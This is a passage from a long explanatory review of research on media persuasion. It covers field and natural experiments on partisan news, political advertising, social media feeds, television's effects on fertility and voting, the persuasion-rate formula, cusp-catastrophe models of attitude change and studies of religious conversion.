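Few people in these villages campaigned for teenage marriage or for silence about domestic violence. Persuasion is harder with political news in the United States, because viewers have firm party loyalties and can choose a channel that agrees with them. This choice, which researchers call selective exposure, limits how much a channel can persuade people who disagree with it, since they seldom watch it.

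The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got round this problem by paying regular viewers of Fox News, the leading conservative channel, to watch the more liberal CNN. Their trial, reported in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), took place in late 2020 with 763 Fox viewers, 92% of whom called themselves Republicans. These viewers watched Fox for about 14 hours a week and CNN for less than half an hour a month, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Broockman and Kalla randomly chose more than 300 of them and paid them to watch CNN for 30 days.

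In follow-up surveys described in *Changing the channel* (Yale Alumni Magazine), people in the CNN group were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate, would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also thought less of Donald Trump and became more aware of bias at Fox, but they did not change their party identification.

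These changes match differences in what the two channels covered. For example, CNN gave much more time to the severity of the pandemic, while Fox repeatedly implied that Biden supported defunding the police. According to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", in which channels choose which facts to report based on whether they help their side. Someone who watches only one channel may then hold mistaken beliefs that a month of watching another can correct. The trial does not separate the effect of watching CNN from any effect of watching less Fox.

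Once the payments stopped, most viewers went back to Fox. Many of the effects seem to have disappeared, although Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive. Selective exposure therefore causes effects to fade as well as hindering persuasion in the first place, because people who return to their usual channel hear its version of events again. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers "don't want to watch alternatives". In a six-month trial in South Africa, sending people fact-checks through WhatsApp also had only limited effects on which news they chose.

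However, Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that a partisan channel's non-political qualities can attract viewers who do not fully share its slant, and that these viewers then watch out of habit. If so, the channel's regular audience includes people it could still persuade.

### Political advertising and campaign contact

Advertisements are much shorter than a month of news, and most voters have already heard of the candidates. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale.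 The effect on voting intentions was smaller and not statistically significant.

Participants in these survey experiments had to watch the advertisements, so a single viewing at home would probably have less effect. The effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, for different parties, in contested and safe states, and early and late in the campaign. This is evidence against the idea that a small average hides large effects on particular groups, at least for the groups that the researchers compared.

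In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 earlier field experiments in which campaigns contacted voters, for example by visiting, telephoning or writing to them, and ran nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was about zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters when they made contact months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns could also have some effect when a candidate took an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might object to it.

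This "minimal effects" finding applies only to the choice between candidates in general elections, where most voters can already learn what they want to know from party labels. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where the choice is not between parties. An average near zero also does not rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could decide a close election.

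### Social media advertising and feeds

Online advertisements seem no more powerful. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a trial with almost 63,000 users, removing political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks before the election. This had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. One reason may be that campaigns aimed most of the presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money. Users also kept seeing political posts and news from other sources.

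Changing the whole feed can have a larger effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either a chronological feed or an algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Neither their party identification nor their hostility towards the other party changed significantly.

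Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. It had led people on X to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so they could still see the activists' messages. In the CNN trial, by contrast, viewers returned to their old source of news and most of the effects seem to have faded.

Feeds can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. This changed users' warmth towards the other party by about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect is small, but the researchers changed only the order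 of posts in users' own feeds.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

The pooled average for stories is almost three times as large in laboratory experiments as in field experiments, but the two tested different stories. *Encouraging Community Action Against Teacher Absenteeism* (Wilke, Green and Tan, 2021) provides a better comparison because it tested the same films in both settings. Some of the Ugandan festivals showed three short dramas about parents who join together to deal with absent teachers. The researchers measured whether viewers would take action, such as raising the problem at a village meeting, rather than wait or move their child to another school.

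In the laboratory-like test, 689 villagers individually watched films on a tablet and answered questions shortly afterwards. The dramas about teachers increased willingness to act by 12.3 points. Among people who saw them at the festivals, the effect was 4.2 points after two months and 4.8 after eight. The researchers had assigned only 61 people to watch these dramas on a tablet, so the 12.3-point estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, and chance could just barely explain the gap between the two settings.

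If the gap is real, a likely cause is that people watched less attentively at the festivals. People with a tablet could also guess more easily what the interviewer hoped to hear. Fading may account for some of the gap, but the effect did not decline between two months and eight, so any fading must have happened in the first two months.

Competing messages probably mattered little here, because hardly anyone argues that teachers should stay away from school. They matter much more in an American election, when voters hear from both sides for months and already know which party they prefer. A partisan channel or campaign also has more trouble changing minds because the people most willing to listen tend to agree with it already.

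Even a film without opponents affects only the people who see it. About a fifth of the villagers Wilke and colleagues interviewed had gone to the festivals, and the researchers found no sign that the message had spread to anyone else, including people who knew someone who had attended. If those who attended changed by 4.2 points and nobody else changed, the average change across the village was about 0.8 points. The same films had moved people by 12 points when they watched alone on a tablet.

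## Natural experiments with films, series and channels

Field experiments with broadcasts have usually lasted between an hour and a year. Researchers can't randomly give half a country a television channel for a decade, so economists study longer exposure through natural experiments. These occur when an accident of history or geography, such as a mountain that blocks a signal, brings a broadcast to some places and not to others. Economists then compare how people in the two sets of places vote, how many children they have, or how they treat minorities.

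### What the method assumes

Places that get a channel early tend to be larger than places that get it late, so a direct comparison of their votes would be misleading. Economists often compare changes in the vote instead. If the Republican vote rises by 4 points in towns that get a conservative channel and by 3.5 points in towns that do not, the channel's effect is estimated at 0.5 points. This assumes that the vote would otherwise have risen equally in both sets of towns.

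A natural experiment is reliable only if this assumption holds. If the channel went to towns that were already becoming more conservative, some of the 0.5 points would have come anyway. Economists can check whether the two sets of towns were already diverging politically before the channel existed. But this check can't rule out the effects of anything else that arrived at the same time as the channel, such as a new factory.

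### The persuasion rate

Most people in a town with a new channel never watch it, and some of those who do already agree with it. A small change across the whole town can therefore conceal a much larger effect on the people whom the channel could have persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, compare studies using the persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

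f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T means places with the broadcast and C means places without it. yT and yC are the shares of people in each who do what the message encourages, such as voting Republican. eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and eC can be above zero because some people may get the channel by satellite. y0 is the share who would do what the message encourages even if nobody received it, and f is the persuasion rate in percent.

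To derive the formula, let p be the fraction of the unpersuaded people reached by the message who then change their behaviour. A share y0 would vote Republican anyway. The message reaches a share e of the remaining 1 − y0 and convinces a fraction p of those, so the total share who vote Republican is

y = y0 + e × p × (1 − y0)

Subtracting this equation for C from the same equation for T leaves yT − yC = (eT − eC) × p × (1 − y0). Dividing both sides by (eT − eC) × (1 − y0) gives p, and multiplying p by 100 gives the percentage f.

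A small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a leaflet that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of people received the leaflet and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / 0.1 × 1 / 0.2, or 50%.

The derivation assumes that the message reaches supporters and non-supporters equally often, and that everyone it reaches has the same chance of being persuaded. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true of a partisan news channel.

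### Fox News and the 2000 election

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) is the best-known use of the persuasion rate. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was on cable in about 20% of the towns in the paper's sample. Whether a town had it depended partly on which company ran the local cable system. AT&T Broadband offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which reached an agreement with Fox later, offered it in 7.5%.

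DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.42 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in other towns in the same congressional district. The difference was 0.69 points when they compared towns in the same county. Between 1988 and 1996, the towns that had the channel in 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than the others, which supports the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without Fox News.

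These figures are shares of votes cast, whereas y in the formula is a share of all adults. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore used a version that allows for turnout:

f = 100 × (vT − vC) / (eT − eC) × t² / d

Here vT and vC are the Republican shares of the vote in the two sets of towns, t is turnout (0.560), and d is the share of all adults who vote Democratic (0.306). The last term is about 1.02. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that having the channel on cable raised the share of residents who watched it each week by 12.7 percentage points, so the lower vote estimate gives 100 × 0.0042 / 0.127 × 1.02, or 3.4%.

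A hypothetical town of 10,000 adults illustrates the result. Before Fox News arrives on cable, 2,537 vote Republican, 3,063 vote Democratic and 4,400 stay at home. The channel gains 1,271 viewers, of whom about 949 would not otherwise have voted Republican. If it persuades 3.4% of those 949, the Republicans gain 32 votes, 13 from Democratic voters and 19 from non-voters. The Republican share of the vote rises from 45.3% to 45.7%.

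The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. The 12.7% figure is based on everyone who would remember watching Fox News in the past week. A stricter, diary-based measure includes only people who watched for at least half an hour without a break. Because this audience is much smaller, the same change in votes implies a much higher rate.

| Towns compared within | Who counts as a viewer | Extra viewers (% of residents) | Vote shift (points) | Persuasion rate |
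|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | Remembers watching | 12.7 | 0.42 | 3.4% |
| County | Remembers watching | 8.6 | 0.69 | 8.3% |
| Congressional district | Half an hour in a diary | 3.7 | 0.42 | 11.6% |
| County | Half an hour in a diary | 2.5 | 0.69 | 28.3% |

Each rate is also imprecise. The margin of error for the highest runs from about 8% to 48%. All four rates may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that Republicans were no more likely than others to watch Fox News, but they were. If the channel therefore reached fewer people whom it could persuade, it must have persuaded a larger share of them to produce the same change in votes.

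An earlier draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's paper had found no effect, so independent confirmation matters. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) instead used the channel number that a cable company happened to give Fox News, which affects how much people watch it. They estimated that an extra two and a half minutes of viewing a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. With new data, they also found an effect in 2000 of roughly the size that DellaVigna and Kaplan had reported. The effect had grown by 2008, as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

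Other partisan media seem to have had similar persuasion rates but very different effects on the vote. Access to NTV, the only major Russian channel that did not support the government in the 1999 parliamentary election, changed vote shares by 2.2 points, about five times as much as Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate of 10.2% for NTV and cite 11.6% for Fox News. Much of the difference in votes came from how many people each channel reached. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow also describe a study of American newspapers between 1868 and 1940, which found that the opening or closing of a partisan paper had no significant effect on the Republican vote share.

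### Television and family life

Programmes made only to entertain may also change how people live. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied the arrival of cable television in rural India, using yearly interviews with 2,700 households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable reached 21 of the villages during that time. Compared with women in villages where access to cable did not change, women in these villages became less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to prefer a son, more involved in household decisions and less likely to be pregnant.

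Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the same data. They reproduced most of the results but questioned their interpretation. The measure of attitudes to violence counted how many of six reasons for wife-beating each woman accepted, and cable reduced this count by 0.16. Jensen and Oster had described one of the six questions as asking about a wife whose family had failed to provide money or jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the effect fell to 0.11 and was only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected all six reasons did not change with cable.

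Cable also had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. These women watched less television, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, because in villages with cable, 83% of those with a set at home watched at least once a week.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubt that attitudes could change within a year of cable's arrival, and suspect that something else was changing in the villages. Only 21 villages gained cable, so the statistically significant results may also be false or exaggerated. The evidence is stronger for women's say in household decisions than for attitudes to violence.

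Brazil provides a much larger natural experiment. The average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a policy of population control. Over the same period, the television network Rede Globo spread across the country, broadcasting soap operas, called novelas, about families far smaller than most real ones. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

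La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in areas that Globo's signal reached at different times. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, coverage reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, which is about 6% of the average chance and similar to the effect of two more years of schooling. Births did not change significantly among women under 25, but fell by 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

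The evidence suggests that Globo did not simply expand first into places where families were already shrinking. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and births in an area began to fall only after the signal arrived. Coverage in neighbouring areas had no effect on births there.

It is harder to show that the novelas themselves were responsible, because television also brought advertising, news and a new way to spend the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues found that parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas, so viewers were at least paying attention. Births also fell more among women close in age to the main female characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births, which suggests that television alone was not enough, although a second channel probably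 changes less in a home that already has Globo. The census recorded births but not opinions, so the women may have come to want fewer children, or may have wanted fewer already and learned from the novelas that this was acceptable.

### Entertainment and politics

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the 1980s, years before he entered politics. It showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and had no news programmes until 1991. In 1985 about half the population could receive a good signal, and by the end of 1990 almost everyone could.

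In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) calculated how strong Mediaset's signal was in each municipality in 1985 and how strong it would have been on flat land, and used the difference to isolate the effect of hills and mountains. Municipalities that received Mediaset early gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994, and the gap persisted over five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it disappeared, but those municipalities gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party led by a former comedian.

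The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. Those who received them as children did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy as adults and were less interested in politics. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. Older viewers became attached to Mediaset and went on to watch its news, which favoured Berlusconi, so slanted news may have influenced them more than entertainment did.

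Economists cannot calculate a persuasion rate for Mediaset because there are no figures for who watched it in the early 1980s, so they do not know the difference in exposure between the treatment and control groups (eT − eC). The study also assumes that, within a small area, towns behind a hill did not differ politically from towns in front of it. The signal was unrelated to how people had voted before, which supports this assumption.

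The economist Desmond Ang studied *The Birth of a Nation*, which toured the United States for about five years after its release in 1915, reaching different counties at different times. Ang found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county. Counties on the tour also had more support for the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s.

Distributors chose where to show the film, and may have preferred places where White audiences already sympathised with it. Ang therefore estimated the film's effect on the Klan using the locations of theatres built before it came out. This helps only if counties with theatres would not have become more favourable to the Klan anyway, for example because they had larger towns. The sudden rise in violence is harder to explain by such differences between counties, but lynchings and riots were rare, so the estimate is based on few events. A riot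 also needs only a small crowd, so the film could have emboldened people who were already racist without changing the average opinion in the county.

### Films that supposedly changed policy

Many people believe that particular films or programmes changed national policy. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is a common example. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. President Ronald Reagan saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

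The methods described so far cannot test this claim. The film aired nationwide on the same night, so there are no towns without it to use as a comparison. If it worked by influencing Reagan, he is a single case with nothing to compare him to. His diary is good evidence that he was upset, but he already disliked nuclear weapons, and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came to power before the treaty.

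The order of events can weaken a claim that a film changed policy. In 2005, California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, set targets for reducing emissions. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and the state passed a major climate law a few months later. The film may have helped the law to pass, but it cannot have started the policy. Surveys of people who saw it in cinemas could not show whether it helped, because they were probably more worried about the climate than other people before they saw it.

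The claim about gay rights is usually about years of television rather than one film. In 2012 Joe Biden, then vice-president, said the sitcom *Will & Grace* had done more than almost anything else to educate Americans about gay people. Support for gay rights rose as gay characters became more common on television, but each could have contributed to the other, since networks are more willing to show gay characters when audiences accept them. More Americans were also learning that they had gay friends and relatives, which could also have increased support.

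A natural experiment would need some accident, such as poor reception, that gave certain areas much less of the programme. Even then, it could miss an effect on national policy. If a film persuades Congress to pass a law, the law applies equally to towns that saw the film and towns that did not, so comparing the towns would not reveal that effect. The lack of good evidence that famous films changed policy is therefore only weak evidence that they did not.

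### Why years of exposure might matter

A single political advertisement moves a candidate's rating by about 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale, and the effects of most films fade. A channel can have a larger effect because people watch it repeatedly, which renews the effect as it fades. Suppose that each week of viewing moves someone's attitude by 0.2 points, and that 5% of the accumulated effect disappears every week. The effect grows until the weekly gain equals the weekly loss, which happens at 0.2 / 0.05, or 4 points. If the person stops watching, half of the effect disappears in about 14 weeks. The same arithmetic could apply to repeated conversations with an AI system.

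This would explain why the effects of a month of CNN seem to have faded once viewers went back to Fox News, while the effect of Fox News on voting did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, when the channel was still on the air. The sum is probably too high, because people get used to repetition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe several studies in which an advertisement's effect diminished as it was repeated.

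But simple accumulation cannot explain the Italian results. In the example, the effect almost reaches its limit after a year, so a place that got the channel late would soon catch up with one that got it early. Almost all of Italy had Mediaset by 1990, yet the difference in voting lasted until 2008. A few extra years of Mediaset must have changed something more durable, such as what children learned or which channel older people trusted.

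Long exposure also gives people more chances to act. A woman who watches one novela may not be deciding that month whether to have another child, but she will face that decision many times over ten years. When a whole town watches the same programmes, people may also change because their neighbours have. In India, women in homes without a television also became more involved in household decisions after cable arrived, although Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out that many of them may have watched in other people's homes.

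### Why these studies seldom reveal whose mind changed

Election results give totals for towns, not the choices of individual voters. If the Republican share of the vote rises by half a point, some Democrats may have switched sides, or some conservatives who usually stay at home may have voted. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts, so part of its effect came from people who may not have changed their opinions. Their later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, estimates separate rates for Democrats who switched and non-voters who turned out, but these estimates also rely on totals.

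Surveys of individuals help only if they began before the broadcast arrived, and few did. Durante and colleagues could identify which age groups were affected most, but people who first saw Mediaset as small children had no earlier vote to compare with.

Even a precise persuasion rate would not show how far anyone's views moved, because a slight push is enough to change the vote of someone who is almost undecided. If Fox News persuaded 8 in every 100 of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, the election results would be the same whether all eight shifted only a little or one became a committed conservative while the other seven barely moved.

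## Gradual shifts and sudden conversions

The same average change can come from a small change in everyone or a large change in a few people. Suppose 100 people rate their support for admitting refugees from 0 to 100 before and after watching a film, and the average rises by 5 points. Every viewer may have moved up by 5 points, or five may have converted from complete opposition (0) to complete support (100) while the other 95 didn't change. Most studies of media persuasion report averages, so the film would look equally persuasive either way.

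### Telling the two apart

Checking whether people's answers became more spread out after a film can fail to distinguish a few sudden conversions from many small shifts. Suppose 100 people's answers have an average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 25 before the film. If everyone moves up by 5 points, the SD stays at 25. If five people go from 0 to 100 and the rest don't change, the SD falls slightly, to 24.5, because those five have only moved from one extreme to the other.

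The spread of individual changes is more informative, but researchers can measure it only by questioning the same people twice. If everyone moves by 5 points, the changes have an SD of zero, whereas if one person in twenty moves by 100 points and the rest don't move, the SD is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 21.8 points. People's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the film, so a control group is still necessary. If the control group's changes have an SD of 15, the viewers' SD should be about 15 when the film moves everyone by 5 points, and √(15² + 21.8²), or about 26, when it moves one person in twenty by 100.

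This check becomes less useful as converts become rarer. If one viewer in 200 went from 0 to 100, the average would rise by half a point and the SD of the changes would go from 15 to 16.6. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss both differences. Even a few very large individual changes would not prove that anyone had converted, because someone who misreads which end of the scale means "agree" can give the same answers as a convert.

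Comparing groups of viewers does not solve the problem either. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements had similar effects on supporters of different parties, but that comparison would not have revealed a few converts spread evenly among the parties. Some experiments with AI persuaders report the share of opponents who changed sides. This provides information beyond the average, but it counts a person who moves from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale the same as one who moves from 0 to 100.

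A distribution with two humps, one near each end of the scale, suggests that people tend to settle on one side or the other, but it does not show how they got there. They may have crossed the middle in an evening or over ten years, or they may have stayed on the side where they grew up. Only individual histories, preferably recorded at the time, can distinguish these possibilities.

### Size, speed and breadth

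A change of view can be large or small, fast or slow, and confined to one opinion or spread across a whole outlook. These properties need not go together. A student who gives up meat the day after a class on factory farming has made a large, fast change, but a narrow one if her politics, friends and religion stay the same. A socialist who becomes a conservative over twenty years has changed slowly, but may end up with a different party, different friends and a different idea of what sort of person he is. Only the socialist's change is a conversion in the sense of a large change in outlook, identity and conduct together.

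Researchers must question people repeatedly to measure the speed of a change, and ask about many things besides the topic of the film to measure its breadth. In most of the experiments with films and games, researchers asked about one topic on one day, so they could have detected a large change in an opinion but not a conversion.

### The cusp model

Gradual pressure can produce a sudden change, and a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory describes how. A "catastrophe" in this sense is just a jump. The version that psychologists use most is the cusp model, which Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, express with the equation

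α + βy − y³ = 0

When the equation is applied to attitudes, y is how favourable a person is, with negative values meaning opposition. The push, α, combines everything that inclines the person either way, such as arguments, news and friends, and β is the person's involvement in the issue. The attitude rises when the left side of the equation is positive, falls when it is negative, and stops changing when it is zero.

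For a person with β = 3 and no push in either direction, the equation becomes 3y − y³ = 0, which has the solutions −1.73, 0 and 1.73. Her position is stable at −1.73 and 1.73 but not at 0, where the slightest disturbance will send her to one side, like a ball balanced on top of a hill. A highly involved person is therefore either for or against, with no stable position in between.

If she starts at −1.73 and the push in favour slowly grows, her resting point gradually rises until it disappears. It disappears when the slope of the left side, β − 3y², reaches zero, which for β = 3 happens at y = −1. Putting y = −1 into the equation gives α = 2. Once the push passes 2, the only resting point left is close to y = 2, so she jumps there from −1. If the push then drops to zero, she stays in favour, at 1.73. She jumps back only if a push in the opposite direction takes α below −2. Physicists call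 this dependence on past positions hysteresis.

The table compares her with an uninvolved person, for whom β is −3.

| Push (α) | Uninvolved person | Involved opponent, as the push grows | The same person after the jump, as the push recedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.60 | −2.00 | 1.00, then falls to −2.00 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |

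The push needed for a jump grows faster than involvement (β). It equals 2 × (β/3)^1.5, so doubling β from 3 to 6 raises the required push from 2 to about 5.7.

If attitudes work like this, experiments could underestimate what a message can do. Raising the push from 0 to 1 moves the involved opponent by only 0.2, and a researcher would call the message weak. The same message might convert someone for whom earlier messages had already raised the push to 1.5. The model would also explain why some changes could last while most effects of films fade. When the push ends, the uninvolved person's attitude returns to zero, but the involved person's, once converted, does not return to −1.73.

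Involved people may resist changing their minds because their judgements support each other, an explanation the equation alone doesn't provide. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both think Donald Trump is charismatic, honest and competent. Alice's judgements depend heavily on one another. If she reads that Trump has made a serious mistake, she must either dismiss the report or rethink her other judgements too, and dismissing it is easier. Bob's judgements are only loosely connected, so he can decide that Trump is less competent without changing anything else.

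Dalege and colleagues analysed American election surveys of 18,795 people from 1980 to 2012. They found that judgements of presidential candidates were more closely connected among people who were more interested in the campaign. Attitudes were also more stable, and more closely related to how people voted, in groups with closer connections. This fits the explanation of why strong attitudes resist change, but the surveys did not follow anyone through a sudden change.

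People could also settle into one of two stable positions because they discount arguments against their own view. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) uses an experiment on energy policy to model people who read equally good arguments for and against a position. In the model, people who discount opposing arguments only slightly drift towards the middle. Once the bias passes a critical strength, the middle becomes unstable and they drift towards whichever extreme is nearer.

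### How well the cusp fits real attitudes

In 1994 the psychologists Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak proposed that attitudes behave like points on a scale when an issue is unimportant to people, and like categories when it is important. Under this theory, most people would hold views near the middle on unimportant issues and change them gradually, but would cluster at the extremes on important issues and change abruptly.

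Some evidence supports this proposal. On 14 political issues, people who considered an issue more important also held more extreme views about it. But people who were more involved in politics generally were not more extreme on particular issues. A correlation between importance and extremity is also weak evidence, since having a strong opinion about something may make it seem important. It also doesn't test the more surprising part of the proposal, which concerned abrupt change.

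Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, tested the cusp model more directly with Dutch survey data. People rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the government must force companies to share profits with workers as much as with shareholders. The researchers treated a person's left-right political position as the main source of the push, and a 12-question score for political involvement as β. They concluded that the data supported the model.

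Grasman and colleagues later reanalysed data from the same 1,387 people with new software. They compared the cusp with a straight line and with a logistic curve, which can rise very steeply but never has two resting points. They scored each model using the AIC, which balances fit against complexity and is lower for better models. The cusp fitted best by a wide margin, scoring 3,624 against 3,955 for the logistic curve and 3,998 for the straight line.

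The cusp model's better fit is weaker evidence for sudden jumps than it seems. Only 52 of the 1,387 people, or 4%, had a combination of push and involvement for which the fitted model has two stable positions. A common guideline is at least 10%, though Grasman and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and prefer the comparison with the logistic curve. For most of the others, the model predicted a lopsided distribution with a single peak. The cusp model may therefore have fit better mainly because it can describe lopsided answers, which doesn't require jumps.

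There are other reasons for caution. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledged that involvement may be correlated with the attitude, whereas the simplest version of the model keeps the two separate. Since the 1970s, critics have objected that social scientists choose the two controlling variables to suit themselves and then look for patterns that resemble a cusp. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) reports that the model has had limited practical use because it is difficult to fit and to compare with alternatives. Most importantly, the Dutch data recorded people's attitudes at only one time, so they can't show whether anyone's attitude changed suddenly, which is the evidence the model needs.

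A broader test had mixed results. In a newer model by van der Maas and others, each attitude is a network that behaves approximately like a cusp, and attention to an issue pushes people towards the extremes. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025) tested the model's predictions with five large surveys together covering 79 countries. The predictions held for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. For general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either made no difference or had effects that contradicted the model. One possible reason is that vaccination is a specific choice, whereas "left" and "right" combine many opinions that a person may hold with different strengths.

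Experiments with voters provide a different kind of evidence for a threshold. In 2010 the political scientist David Redlawsk and colleagues reported a simulated election campaign in which people chose a favourite candidate and then saw unfavourable information about that candidate. A little made them like the candidate more, apparently because they were defending their choice, but after enough of it their ratings fell. Redlawsk called this a tipping point. The experiment shows that people can resist information for a while and then give way, but not that they have two stable positions. The candidates were also invented, so people could abandon them without losing friends or their sense of who they are.

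### Religious converts

Researchers know more about religious converts than political ones. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American philosopher and psychologist William James wrote that a man is converted when religious ideas, "previously peripheral in his consciousness, now take a central place". This definition describes how much a person's outlook changes, and James allowed that the change could be sudden or gradual.

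Sudden converts do not seem to change more than gradual ones. *Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998) compared three groups of Christian students at an American university: 40 who reported a conversion in the previous two years, 40 who had become more religious without one, and 50 whose religious lives had not changed. The students described themselves as they were six months before the change and at the time of the study. On a measure of spiritual experience and closeness to God, the average rose by 5.2 points among the converts and 4.5 points among those who had become more religious without a conversion, and stayed about the same among the unchanged students. Self-esteem and confidence also rose by similar amounts in the two groups that had changed.

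With 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. The students were also relying on memory, and the researchers asked them whether they had experienced a conversion, not how long it took, so some of the "converts" may have changed slowly. Still, Zinnbauer and Pargament had expected the converts to change much more, and they found no evidence of this.

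Dramatic conversions, in which a vision or voice suddenly changes someone, also seem to be unusual. In *Spiritual and Religious Transformations in America*, Smith (2005) analysed interviews with a representative sample of 1,328 American adults. Half reported at least one religious turning point or life-changing spiritual experience. When asked what had happened, 79% of these people described what came before and what was different afterwards, but no moment of change. Some may have had such a moment and not mentioned it, since survey answers tend to be short. But if visions and voices were typical, more people would probably have mentioned them.

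Many of the changes were also modest. Smith reports that 16% of those who had changed said the experience had altered their lives "a great deal" in all six areas they were asked about, which included goals, relationships and daily activities. More than a third did not give that answer for any area. People reported a great deal of change more often in how meaningful life seemed (52%) than in their daily activities (27%).

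People who had changed long ago reported as much change as those who had changed recently, and they prayed and went to church as often. This might mean that the effects of conversion last, unlike those of most films. But someone whose faith faded after a year may no longer think of the experience as a turning point, and would then be missing from the comparison.

Surveys that question the same people before and after the change avoid this problem. *Is Becoming Born-Again a Transformative Experience?* (2020), by the political scientist Ryan Burge, used three of them. About one American in ten began or stopped identifying as a born-again Christian over roughly five years. Burge scored church attendance from 1 (never) to 6 (more than once a week). Fewer than 10% of the newly born-again rose by more than two steps, just over half attended as often as before, and between 17% and 24% attended less.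 Between half and three quarters stayed at about the same point on a scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. In a statistical model, becoming born-again was associated with a 7% rise in attendance and no significant change in party.

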